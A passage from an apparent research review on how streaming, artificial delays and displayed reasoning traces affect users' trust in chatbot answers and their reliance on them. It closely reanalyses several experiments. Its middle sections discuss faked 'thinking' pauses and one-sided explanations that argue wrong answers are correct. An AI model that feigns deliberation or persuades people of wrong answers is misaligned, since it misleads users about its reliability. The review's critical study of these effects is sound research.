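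Voters could add labels to explain their choice. When the same text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The labels are weak evidence about what people believed, since someone who has already decided to vote against an answer may pick "incorrect" to justify the vote. Even so, the result contradicts what the site's designers expected, which was that faster answers might seem more reliable.

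One explanation is the labor illusion, in which streamed text looks like work and a block of text looks like a stock reply. But streamed text may also be easier to follow, or hold attention better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng can't tell these explanations apart with their data. They propose an experiment that tells half of the readers that software sets the pace of the text, regardless of how much work the model has done. If readers prefer streamed text because they believe it reflects effort, the preference should weaken in that half.

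The contrast between the two answers on the screen explains only part of the penalty. A replayed answer usually appeared beside one that was still being written, which could have made the replay look low-effort. But replays also received fewer thumbs-ups from visitors when both answers were replays, though the drop was about half as large. The sample was also limited, since the ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the answers that the site could have replayed, and many of those prompts were short questions, such as one asking for the capital of France.

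Chen, Zhu and Zheng then tested whether users were more likely to vote for streamed answers that took longer. They used days when heavy traffic slowed a particular model for reasons unrelated to any one visitor's question, because slow answers usually also differ from fast ones in length and difficulty. Across 324,029 conversations, they detected no advantage for slower answers. Doubling the time changed an answer's chance of winning a vote by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points.

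Longer waits did make people more likely to leave. Doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%, and most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. The researchers found the same tendency in nearly 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a website that offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect the conversations. WildChat users were not comparing models, so the effect isn't limited to voting sites. But some people leave because they have their answer, so leaving doesn't necessarily mean they were dissatisfied.

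This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues, whose participants found slower answers more thoughtful. Chen, Zhu and Zheng argue that the two studies changed different parts of the wait. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word and kept the speed of the text constant, whereas heavy traffic lengthened the total time until the last word. The voting site also displayed neither answer until both models had begun, so a late first word delayed both answers and could hardly make one look more thoughtful than the other.

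The three studies also agree more than their headline findings suggest, since none found that people kept giving more credit as the wait grew. Tan and colleagues found no gain in perceived thoughtfulness between 9 and 20 seconds, and Buell and Norton found that people valued the travel site less with longer waits. In all three studies, most of the benefit came from how the wait or the answer appeared at the start. Their settings differ too much to say how long an ideal pause would be, or whether there is one.

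### Reasoning displayed as belief

The wording of a display may affect whether people feel the system lived up to it. In *Chatbot Agents Displaying Non-factive Reasoning Enhance Expectation Confirmation*, Göldi and Rietsche (2024) start from a dilemma that Khadpe and colleagues' travel chatbot also illustrated. Designers often hear that they should keep expectations low to avoid disappointing users, but high expectations attract users in the first place.

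In three studies with 280 people in total, Göldi and Rietsche compared displays that presented a chatbot's intermediate reasoning as knowledge with ones that presented it as belief. Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false, which is why philosophers call "believe" a non-factive verb. Cox and colleagues describe the belief display as a brain icon with phrases such as "I believe that the user stated". People who saw reasoning presented as belief agreed more that the system had met their expectations.

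Both "I believe" and a brain icon attribute a state of mind to the program, but the phrase is also a warning that the program might have misunderstood. Kim and colleagues found that another first-person phrase, "I'm not sure, but", made people agree with a medical chatbot less often. Göldi and Rietsche instead measured how well a system met users' expectations. A higher score could mean that users were ready for the system's mistakes or that they never noticed them.

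### Is it deceptive to add a delay?

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools "might deliberately pace responses, even if the model could respond faster". The technology writer Mike Elgan objects to this advice in *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"* (2026). He argues that the participants who preferred slower answers falsely believed the program had considered their question more carefully. In his view, designers who add a delay to produce that belief are tricking users, and researchers who discover such a mistake should correct it instead of recommending ways to use it.

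Elgan argues that a fake pause differs from the loading animations and progress bars that software has always had. Nobody thinks a progress bar is conscious, he says, but a growing number of people believe that chatbots think or feel, and a fake pause strengthens that belief. He would make all answers as fast as possible.

In his subtitle, he accuses the researchers of wanting slow responses "to make people trust the answer more", but the delays had no detectable effect on trust in their experiment. A reasoning model that takes a minute has usually done more computing than one that takes a second, so inferring effort from a wait can be reasonable. The inference fails when the developer adds a delay unrelated to the computation, and users can't tell from the screen whether that has happened.

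Tan and colleagues raise much of this objection themselves. They warn that artificial pacing can become "performative deliberation". Earlier research on deceptive design uses this term for timing that imitates mental effort and leads users to overestimate a system's reasoning or competence. Tan and colleagues expect novices to be more vulnerable than experts. They also warn that even a short artificial wait could be dangerous in health care or other urgent settings.

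But they do not reject artificial delays altogether. They discuss "benevolent deception", in which designers mislead users for the users' own good, and say its ethics depend on whether a truthful alternative exists and how it affects long-term trust. They argue that delays from real computation need little justification, but that if designers choose the pace to influence how people interpret an answer, users should get an explanation or some control over the pace. NYU Tandon leaves open whether designers should tell users.

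However, if people find a delayed answer more thoughtful only because they think the program was deliberating, telling them that it was not should remove the benefit. If the benefit survives disclosure, the delay works in some other way, and the charge of deception is much weaker. The experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose would test this for streaming, and a similar one could test it for pauses before the first word.

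*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) emphasizes the user's part more. It describes cues such as "typing dots" as keeping users from reflecting, and argues that users contribute to the deception when they go along with a program's human-like performance. On this view, users who recognize their part in the deception can stop playing along. That may be true of dots that everyone recognizes as decoration, but not of a delay that users mistake for real computation.

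A better reason for a pause is to give users time to think. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-designed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In their own experiment, only five people said they had used the wait productively, for instance to plan their next question. Timing could explain the difference. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, a wait after the recommendation reduced overreliance, but a "thinking" message before it, when users had nothing to check yet, did not help.

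Chen, Zhu and Zheng conclude, on practical rather than ethical grounds, that their results do not support adding delay to make answers seem more thoughtful. Longer waits did not detectably improve users' impressions, and users who waited longer asked fewer follow-up questions.

### Ratings without right answers

These experiments measured impressions and preferences, and none recorded whether people accepted wrong answers. Most could not have, because Buell and Norton gave everyone the same flights, and there is no correct answer to a request for a slogan or for advice on guilt about neglected parents. Some prompts on the voting site had right answers, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared votes without scoring the accuracy of the texts.

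A better impression could therefore help or harm users. If streaming makes any text seem less likely to be incorrect, it would make users more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers without helping them tell the two apart. A panel displaying a promise of evidence-based guidance could have the same effect, since the promise appears whether or not the advice is sound.

A better impression may also leave reliance unchanged. In the *PaperTrail* experiment, trust fell but reliance did not change. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend showing readers answers of known accuracy and asking how likely a specific, checkable claim is to be correct before asking for any overall judgment. That would show whether a display changes beliefs about accuracy. To measure overreliance, an experiment would also have to let people accept or reject the answers, as some experiments with full reasoning traces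 have done.

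## Does seeing a reasoning trace make people accept wrong answers?

In several experiments, people who saw a model's reasoning along with its answer usually trusted the system more, or agreed with it more often, than people who saw only the answer. It is less certain that seeing the reasoning makes people accept more wrong answers. In the most direct test, people accepted about 54% of the wrong answers whether or not they saw a raw trace, although the researchers concluded that traces create false trust.

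### Eight exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted to test people who could follow an explanation but could not check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and showed them DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, without being told which were right.

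Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so they had a reason not to approve everything. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random for each person. There were five conditions:

- the answer alone
- R1's raw trace, followed by the answer
- a summary of that trace by another model, followed by the answer
- the answer, followed by a one-sided explanation of why it was correct
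- the answer, followed by arguments for and against it

The last two are post-hoc explanations generated by a different model, DeepSeek-V3. For the one-sided version, V3 was prompted to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

Palod and colleagues report 25 people per condition, though their percentages imply that the first and last conditions had 24. The table shows the acceptance rates, with discrimination (d') and acceptance bias (c) calculated from those rates in the last two columns.

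| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

### Do the numbers support the conclusion?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are right. The results for the one-sided explanation partly support this conclusion. People who saw it accepted more right answers and slightly more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. The results for the trace don't support it, because people who saw the trace accepted right answers almost 15 percentage points more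 often but didn't accept wrong ones more often.

The paper also describes the arguments for and against as the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone, but the summary did the same by a smaller margin. Discrimination was nearly equal for the trace (0.57) and the arguments for and against (0.54), and well above the 0.16 for the answer alone. The trace and the arguments differed mainly in acceptance bias, since people who saw the trace were more inclined to accept answers.

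The difference in bias still matters. When wrong answers are dangerous, as with drug doses, a designer could reasonably prefer to show the arguments for and against, even if they help people tell right answers from wrong ones no better than a trace does.

The trace may have had two effects on how often people accepted wrong answers, which happened to cancel out. According to the signal detection model, if the trace had only lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer, they would have accepted about 62% of the wrong ones. If it had only improved their discrimination, they would have accepted about 46%. Both changes together give the observed 54%. So an unchanged rate of overreliance doesn't mean that people ignored the trace, and with another set of problems the trace could easily raise or lower that rate.

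### What 24 or 25 people per condition can show

An appendix to the study reports significance tests, but none compares the trace with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues instead compared every other condition with the one that gave arguments for and against. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.40 times as high with the trace as with those arguments, and 1.39 times as high with the answer alone, but neither ratio differed reliably from 1. The nearly identical ratios are further evidence that the trace and the answer alone led to similar overreliance.

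The difference in accepted wrong answers between trace and answer alone is −0.2 percentage points. A rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a considerable rise or fall in overreliance. The difference in accepted right answers is 14.6 points, with a margin of about 13, so the interval only just excludes zero. The difference in discrimination is 0.42, with a margin of about 0.5, so it may be due to chance. The true margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgments and people differ in how readily they say yes.

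Two of the appendix's results on how well people judged the answers are statistically significant. People made more correct judgments when they saw the arguments for and against an answer than when they saw the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with the arguments for and against (p = 0.017). Both p-values come from a regression that allows for differences between people and problems. A plain comparison of the percentages, also in the appendix, gives weaker evidence for the first result. It puts the difference at 7.3 percentage points, with a range from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero.

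Showing people arguments for and against an answer is promising but needs a larger test, partly because of what the arguments contain. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The arguments against its answer mostly list mistakes people might make on such a problem, such as getting a sign wrong, and identify no actual flaw. A model could produce a list like that for any answer. The list might make people more cautious without giving them any information about the particular answer, although in this experiment people who saw the arguments also accepted more right answers than people who saw none.

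### A measure that depends on how often the system is wrong

The "false trust" in the study's title is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This is different from overreliance, or F, the share of wrong answers that people accept. If H is again the share of right answers that people accept, and p is the share of the system's answers that are right, then

False trust = F(1 − p) / (F(1 − p) + Hp)

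In this experiment p was 0.5, so false trust with the trace was 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.75), or 41.9%. With the answer alone it was 47.3%, the highest of the five conditions. Palod and colleagues nonetheless state in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they acknowledge the high figure for the answer alone and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

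With the trace, people accepted more right answers and as many wrong ones as without it, so false trust fell. Someone who accepts all eight answers without checking has a false trust of 50%, and so, on average, does someone who tosses a coin for each answer. Someone who accepts only one answer, which happens to be right, has a false trust of zero despite rejecting three other right answers.

Most importantly, the measure depends on the system's error rate. Suppose the acceptance rates in the table held for a system that got 95% of its answers right. Of the answers people accepted, 3.7% would be wrong if they saw the trace and 4.5% if they saw the answer alone. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong, and people would accept about 27 of those with or without the trace. They would reject about 240 right answers if they saw the trace and about 380 if they saw the answer alone.

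This is a calculation rather than an empirical finding, and real acceptance rates would probably change with the error rate, because people tend to check a system less when they find it is usually right. The mistakes of a very accurate system may also be harder to spot. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose a 50% error rate, because false trust would be rare under every display if the system were nearly perfect. This makes differences between displays easier to detect, but a figure such as 42% does not measure how often users of a real product are misled.

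### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on the explanations that chatbots include in ordinary answers. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. These participants took contradictions in an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable, and looked for sources to check the details.

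In the experiment that followed, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of Theta, the fictional language model that Chen, Kim and colleagues later used in their video experiment. The researchers prepared Theta's replies in advance, using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each participant saw all eight combinations of three features: whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

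Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. When reliance shifts in those two directions, people have always become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whatever happens to their general tendency to accept answers. When reliance on both rises, as it did with explanations, that ability may have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

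People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation had no contradiction or when there was no explanation. The researchers used contradictions that the chatbots had produced on their own, so the questions that led to them may have differed in other ways. Chen, Kim and colleagues also found that people agreed less with self-contradictory explanations.

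Kim, Vaughan and colleagues use "explanation" to mean the supporting details given to show why an answer is correct, whether or not they reflect how the model reached it. These details resemble the one-sided explanation in the exam experiment, where acceptance of both right and wrong answers also rose. Neither result shows that a raw trace has the same effect. Such an explanation supports the answer throughout, while a trace often contains abandoned attempts and second thoughts that a careful reader could use as warnings.

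Both explanations and sources also made participants more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. If that holds in ordinary use, explaining a wrong answer could do extra harm, because a follow-up question is one of the few ways a user can discover the mistake.

### When people know something the AI doesn't

A chatbot user often has relevant information that the model lacks. For example, a patient asking about two medicines may know that she reacted badly to one of them years ago. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people use such information less.

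The 752 participants played hiring managers. After seeing ten past decisions, they judged 20 candidates based on ratings for education and experience. For each candidate, they made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision, earning a small payment if it was correct. In the next 20 rounds, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted more than the other two ratings in the formula that determined the correct decision. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

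The control group saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" and no reasoning. The other two groups saw brief or extensive reasoning adapted from the output of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the control group was also told that the AI was thinking, the comparison tests the effect of the displayed reasoning, not the label.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
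| Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when people also knew the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy once people knew the personality rating, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

With the extra rating, people agreed with the AI about four points more often if they had seen its reasoning, a statistically very clear difference. The length of the reasoning had no detectable effect. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that seeing the reasoning led people to trust the AI too much and neglect what only they knew.

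Agreement includes cases where the AI was right or where people had already made the same choice, so it isn't the same as overreliance. The researchers designed the task so that people with the personality rating would be more accurate than the AI, which made additional agreement in those rounds more likely to be a mistake. But they don't report how often people followed wrong recommendations.

The rise in accuracy is measured from the first half of the experiment to the second. Reasoning had already improved people's accuracy slightly in the first half, when the AI was the better judge. Part of the gap between the 18.2-point and 15.0-point rises therefore comes from this higher starting point rather than from neglect of the personality rating.

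The reasoning appeared word by word, which may also have contributed to the effect. On the French voting website, gradual appearance alone made visitors prefer a text. A control group that watched irrelevant text appear at the same speed would show how much of the four points comes from the reasoning itself.

### More trust and no better scores

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools. Participants had to consult an AI at least once per problem and could chat with it as much as they liked. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right exactly half the time. One group saw only the AI's answers, a second saw a summary of its reasoning and the answer, and a third saw its full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to see the answer.

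Before collecting data, Fernandes and colleagues predicted that showing people a reasoning summary or the full trace would improve their scores, but neither did. The average score was 6.18 out of 10 with the answer alone, 6.11 with the summary and 5.46 with the full trace. Trust rose from 3.61 on a five-point scale to 3.83 with the summary and 3.80 with the full trace. Participants in all three groups believed they had solved about eight problems.

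Comparing the summary with the answer alone is the cleaner test because GPT-5 produced both. It is also more relevant to commercial chatbots, which mostly display summaries. People who saw a summary trusted the AI more than those who saw only the answer, but did no better or worse on the problems. One possible flaw is that only the groups shown reasoning had to rate, after every problem, how useful it was and whether it matched the answer. Those questions may have made them take the reasoning more seriously than they otherwise would have.

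The low scores in the full-trace group could have several causes. OpenAI withholds GPT-5's traces, so the researchers used a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, only for this group. The text also differed in length, and participants had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have encouraged people to think for themselves first, which would make the drop more surprising. But participants who didn't press it had only a long trace to rely on.

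Anyone who copied every answer from the AI would have scored 5, and the full-trace group scored closest to that. In their comments, 35% of this group described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. One person "just followed exactly what it suggested", while others found the text so long that they asked the AI to shorten it. These results are consistent with more overreliance, but also with people losing track of the problem and rejecting right answers. Distinguishing between these explanations would require separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

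In the exam experiment, participants judged answers correctly more often when they saw the trace than when they saw the answer alone (60.5% versus 53.1%), while participants here solved fewer problems correctly when they saw the trace. The tasks may explain the difference. Judging whether a given answer is right is a narrower task than choosing among five options, and a high school graduate can partly check the steps of a physics derivation. In a logic problem from the law school test, each wrong option is written to sound plausible, so a fluent argument for one of them may be hard to resist.

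### From human-likeness to deference

Why would reasoning lead people to accept an answer without helping them to judge it? Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, propose an explanation with four steps:

1. A trace uses the language of deliberation. It states an assumption, reconsiders and revises, so users see the system as something that thinks.
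2. Something that thinks is a possible candidate for taking over a judgment. This isn't enough to make people rely on it, since all humans think and there are many whom nobody would ask to calculate a dose of medicine.
3. Users also regard machines as precise and objective, and they have heard for years that AI outperforms experts. The thinker therefore seems superior to them.
4. Users defer to it. They no longer treat its conclusion as one more piece of evidence to weigh, but let it replace their own weighing of the evidence.

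Lack and colleagues call human-likeness the "vehicle" of deference, but say people defer because they perceive a system as authoritative and superior. They add that attributing general mental capacities to a system also encourages people to mistakenly infer broad competence from success at a narrow task. For example, people may assume that a program that detects pneumonia on chest scans can also diagnose rarer diseases on them. The same kind of inference is often correct for a radiologist, because a radiologist's skills have a common basis. Lack and colleagues recommend that AI training courses warn users against asking models to justify their outputs.

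The paper is conceptual, and its evidence comes from earlier studies, mostly in medicine. In one, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and responded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, laypeople who saw explanations from a language model were more inclined to follow the AI, whereas experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice. These studies used post-hoc explanations rather than traces, so they support the last step more than the first.

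The exam experiment gives some reason to doubt that appearing to deliberate matters much. The raw trace had marks of human thinking, such as "But wait: Is that property always valid?", while the one-sided explanation read like a textbook solution. People accepted 64.5% of all answers with the trace and 66.0% with the explanation. If people had to see signs of thinking to be persuaded, the impersonal explanation should have done worse. But a textbook solution may seem more authoritative than a rambling trace, and on this account people defer because of perceived authority.

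The middle steps fit better with Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people followed ChatGPT's advice more often if they attributed more intelligence to it, but not if they attributed more feelings to it. This is roughly what we would expect if following advice depends mostly on perceived ability and little on human-likeness by itself. But the finding was a correlation, and the participants saw no reasoning.

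The hiring experiment partly fits the account. When participants learned that the AI lacked the most important rating, they agreed with it less in every group, so the authority they gave it depended on what it knew. Agreement fell by 11.5 points without reasoning and about 9 points with it, so seeing the reasoning may have preserved some of the AI's authority even when people had good reason to doubt it. None of these experiments asked participants, before and after seeing the reasoning, whether they thought the AI was better at the task than they were. Asking this would test the third step directly and add only one item to the questionnaire.

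### Information or persuasion?

A more favorable account is that traces contain information people can use to judge the answer. A reader may notice a wrong formula or a step that doesn't follow, and reject the answer. If this were the only effect, people who saw traces would accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A third account is that any additional text makes people more willing to accept an answer. They would then accept more right answers and more wrong ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

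The deference account predicts the same acceptance rates as the third account, but adds that users lower their threshold for accepting an answer because they see the model as a superior mind. They might also lower it because fluent text is easy to read or because they are tired. Counting accepted answers can distinguish these explanations from the account based on information, but not from one another.

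*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) provides some support for the information account. The researchers recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them GPT-5's work on arithmetic, factual and logic questions in six formats: a direct answer, an ordinary step-by-step trace, and four more elaborate structures, such as a plan followed by its execution. They had inserted a single error into some of the texts.

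| Format | Inserted errors located | Error-free texts wrongly flagged | Willingness to rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Step-by-step trace | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| Plan, then execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |

With the step-by-step trace, people found more of the errors and flagged fewer sound texts as faulty, and they were also more willing to rely on the reasoning. A display can therefore be both persuasive and informative. People were more willing to rely on the text with the plan than with the direct answer, but they found no more errors and flagged more sound texts as faulty.

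The comparison with the direct answer is weak evidence. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reasoning where an error can be located, and a direct answer contains little or none. Each participant judged each format once in this part of the study, so every percentage is based on a few dozen judgments at most. The questions were also easier than most physics exam problems, and participants knew they were looking for mistakes, unlike a chatbot user who just wants to know whether two medicines are safe together.

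After each judgment in the exam experiment, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The percentages that Palod and colleagues report imply that people who saw traces said yes for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. The traces behind wrong answers therefore seemed only a little less helpful, which suggests that they gave readers few clues that the answers were wrong.

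Acceptance rates differed far more. Participants accepted the wrong answer in 43 of 51 cases when they found its trace helpful, but in only 11 of 49 when they didn't. They rated the trace's helpfulness after judging the answer, though, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had just decided to believe the answer.

Participants judged answers more accurately with a trace only if they did not already know the solution. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 58.9% of the answers correctly with a trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. The gap was similar among those who said they might solve it given more time (61.7% and 47.4%). The pattern reversed among those who said they knew the solution immediately, who judged 63.6% correctly with a trace and 80.0% with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who can solve a problem don't need an explanation.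 However, these subgroups are even smaller than the original groups, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. People who say they know an answer may also be mistaken.

No single account explains all the current evidence. The evidence for a lower threshold for accepting answers is strongest with explanations that argue for an answer, because Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found this effect in a large experiment that counted right and wrong answers separately. The only such count for raw traces comes from about 50 people, and it suggests that traces lower the threshold but also help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The large law school experiment found that summaries increased trust without raising or lowering scores. In the small exam experiment, people overrelied slightly less with summaries than with the answer alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

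Other researchers have been more optimistic about displayed traces. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) cites an experiment by Schelhorn and colleagues (2025) as evidence that traces can improve how people work with AI. Schröppel's own study compared an ordinary trace with a more structured one, and people found the structured one more useful and easier to use. No group saw the answer alone, so the study can't show whether either kind of trace is better than none.

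Comparisons with an answer-only group also average over every trace in the experiment, including sound derivations of right answers, traces with an obvious slip and traces whose mistake only an expert would notice. If traces help people catch the obvious slips but mislead them about the subtle ones, the average might show no effect, however many people take part. To separate these cases, researchers have to vary the reasoning itself. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) do this by changing how correct and how certain the reasoning sounds.

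## When do people notice mistakes in the reasoning they are shown?

Readers notice some kinds of mistakes in a model's reasoning much more often than others. In the largest experiment with planted errors, they flagged about two thirds of contradictions and invented details but 39% of missing steps. They also reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident. Readers can notice a faulty step and still misjudge the answer, but few experiments measured both how often they noticed errors and how well they judged answers.

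### Planted errors in moral reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 crowd workers in the United States each judged one case. They saw a picture and short description of an action, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict that the action was morally acceptable or unacceptable. The reasoning came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. For some participants, the researchers edited the reasoning to contain one of three errors. An omission removed a step the verdict depended on, a contradiction made one step conflict with another, and a hallucination added a detail found in neither the picture nor the description. Other participants saw reasoning without a planted error.

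The cases came from a benchmark that labels each action as acceptable or unacceptable. Half of the participants saw a verdict that matched the label ("right" in the table), and the other half saw one that did not ("wrong"). All participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

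| Reasoning | Error reported (all) | Error reported, verdict right | Error reported, verdict wrong | Trust (1–7), verdict right | Trust (1–7), verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People trusted the system more when it reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning than when it reached the wrong verdict through sound reasoning. That is sensible for readers who can judge the action themselves, but readers who can't judge an answer have to depend more on the reasoning.

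Participants reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, but they weren't necessarily reading more carefully, because they also reported more errors in sound reasoning. Counting error reports as hits when the reasoning was flawed and as false alarms when it was sound, discrimination (d') for omissions is about 1.3 with a right verdict and 0.6 with a wrong one. A wrong verdict seems to have made people more willing to report an error but no better at finding one. These values are rough because each percentage is based on about 100 people, so 4% is about four people. Some people who reported errors in the "sound" reasoning may also have been right, because reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict presumably contains an error.

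Omissions are hard to notice because there is no incorrect statement to catch. For example, every sentence in a reasoning trace about two medicines could be accurate even if the trace leaves out the patient's kidney disease. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have found the missing step too obvious to need stating, so inattention may not explain every missed omission.

People who reported a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for reasoning with no planted error. This is a correlation, and people who disliked the verdict from the start may have been more likely both to report errors and to give low ratings. Of the people shown reasoning with an omission, 27.5% missed it and gave a rating of at least 5 out of 7 for agreement or trust, about twice the share for contradictions (14.5%) or hallucinations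 (13.0%). However, an appendix gives the omission figure as 42% when the verdict was right and 35% when it was wrong, which cannot average to 27.5%, so the ranking of the three errors is more dependable than the percentages.

### Confident wording

The same experiment varied the tone of the reasoning while keeping its length almost constant. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and the confident version used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system hardly differed between the three versions.

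The researchers conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. However, people detected about 58% of the planted errors overall, which is higher than the average for any of the three tones, so those averages seem to include reasoning with no planted error. Confident wording may therefore have also reduced false alarms, which would mean that people became less ready to report errors but no worse at recognizing them. The drop was largest for omissions, though, so confident wording probably did make people miss some real errors.

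Sun and colleagues varied the tone of the reasoning by adding a sentence at the end, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question." Each of their 68 participants saw six answers to simple factual questions. They accepted 96% of the answers when the sentence expressed certainty, 91% when no sentence was added and 84% when it expressed doubt. All the added sentences were in the first person, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of "I think" itself.

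### Rejecting a right answer because of a wrong step

Sun and colleagues also planted a flaw in half of the reasoning. Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The timing of the reasoning made no significant difference. Acceptance was 89% when the reasoning came with the answer, 95% when it came after a short delay and 88% when people had to press a button to see it, but each of these groups had only 22 or 23 people.

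The lower acceptance of flawed reasoning does not necessarily mean that people successfully detected errors, because the answers may all have been right. The researchers took the answers from a fact-checking dataset and altered only the reasoning, and nothing in their description suggests that any answer was wrong. In their published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer correctly says that it is not, because Miami is in Florida. The flawed reasoning first places Miami in California, then notes that the city is on the Atlantic and reaches the right conclusion anyway.

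Participants who rejected an answer after reading flawed reasoning or an expression of doubt were therefore apparently rejecting a correct answer, which is underreliance. The experiment shows that people treat a bad argument as a reason to doubt its conclusion, but it doesn't show that this habit protects them from wrong answers. Sun and colleagues also write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than no reasoning did, but their experiment can't support that comparison because it had no condition without reasoning.

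Several participants said they used the reasoning to check the answer, and one would not trust an answer if any step was wrong. That rule works for a short proof in which every line depends on the one before, but less well for long traces with abandoned attempts. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of how the steps in such traces depend on one another, found that most errors in individual steps were never used to derive the final answer. A reader who rejects any answer with a mistake in its reasoning will therefore reject some answers that don't depend on the mistake.

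### Can a better layout help?

Readers may miss errors because the text is hard to follow. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reorganizing the text helps, in a study of 125 university students. Each student checked ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems and named the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong. One group read ordinary step-by-step text. The others used interactive versions that added color-coded quantities and a summary of the problem to the same content. One of these versions drew the solution as a graph, with quantities as nodes and operations as links between them.

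| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is a poor measure of detection because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group. The second column is more convincing because suspicion alone doesn't reveal which step is wrong. The interactive versions changed several things at once, so the study can't show whether the graph, the colors or the summary helped most. The paper also reports the same overall test statistic for both columns and for response time, almost certainly a copying mistake. However, separate comparisons with ordinary text support the gain in locating errors.

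Even with ordinary text, these students had an easier task than someone reading a raw trace. Each solution had four to seven steps and one planted error, and the students knew to look for mistakes. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people diagnosing full traces said the traces were too long and repetitive, and they lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself. Some gave up on judging the trace by its own steps and searched the web instead.

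### Physicians and step-by-step output

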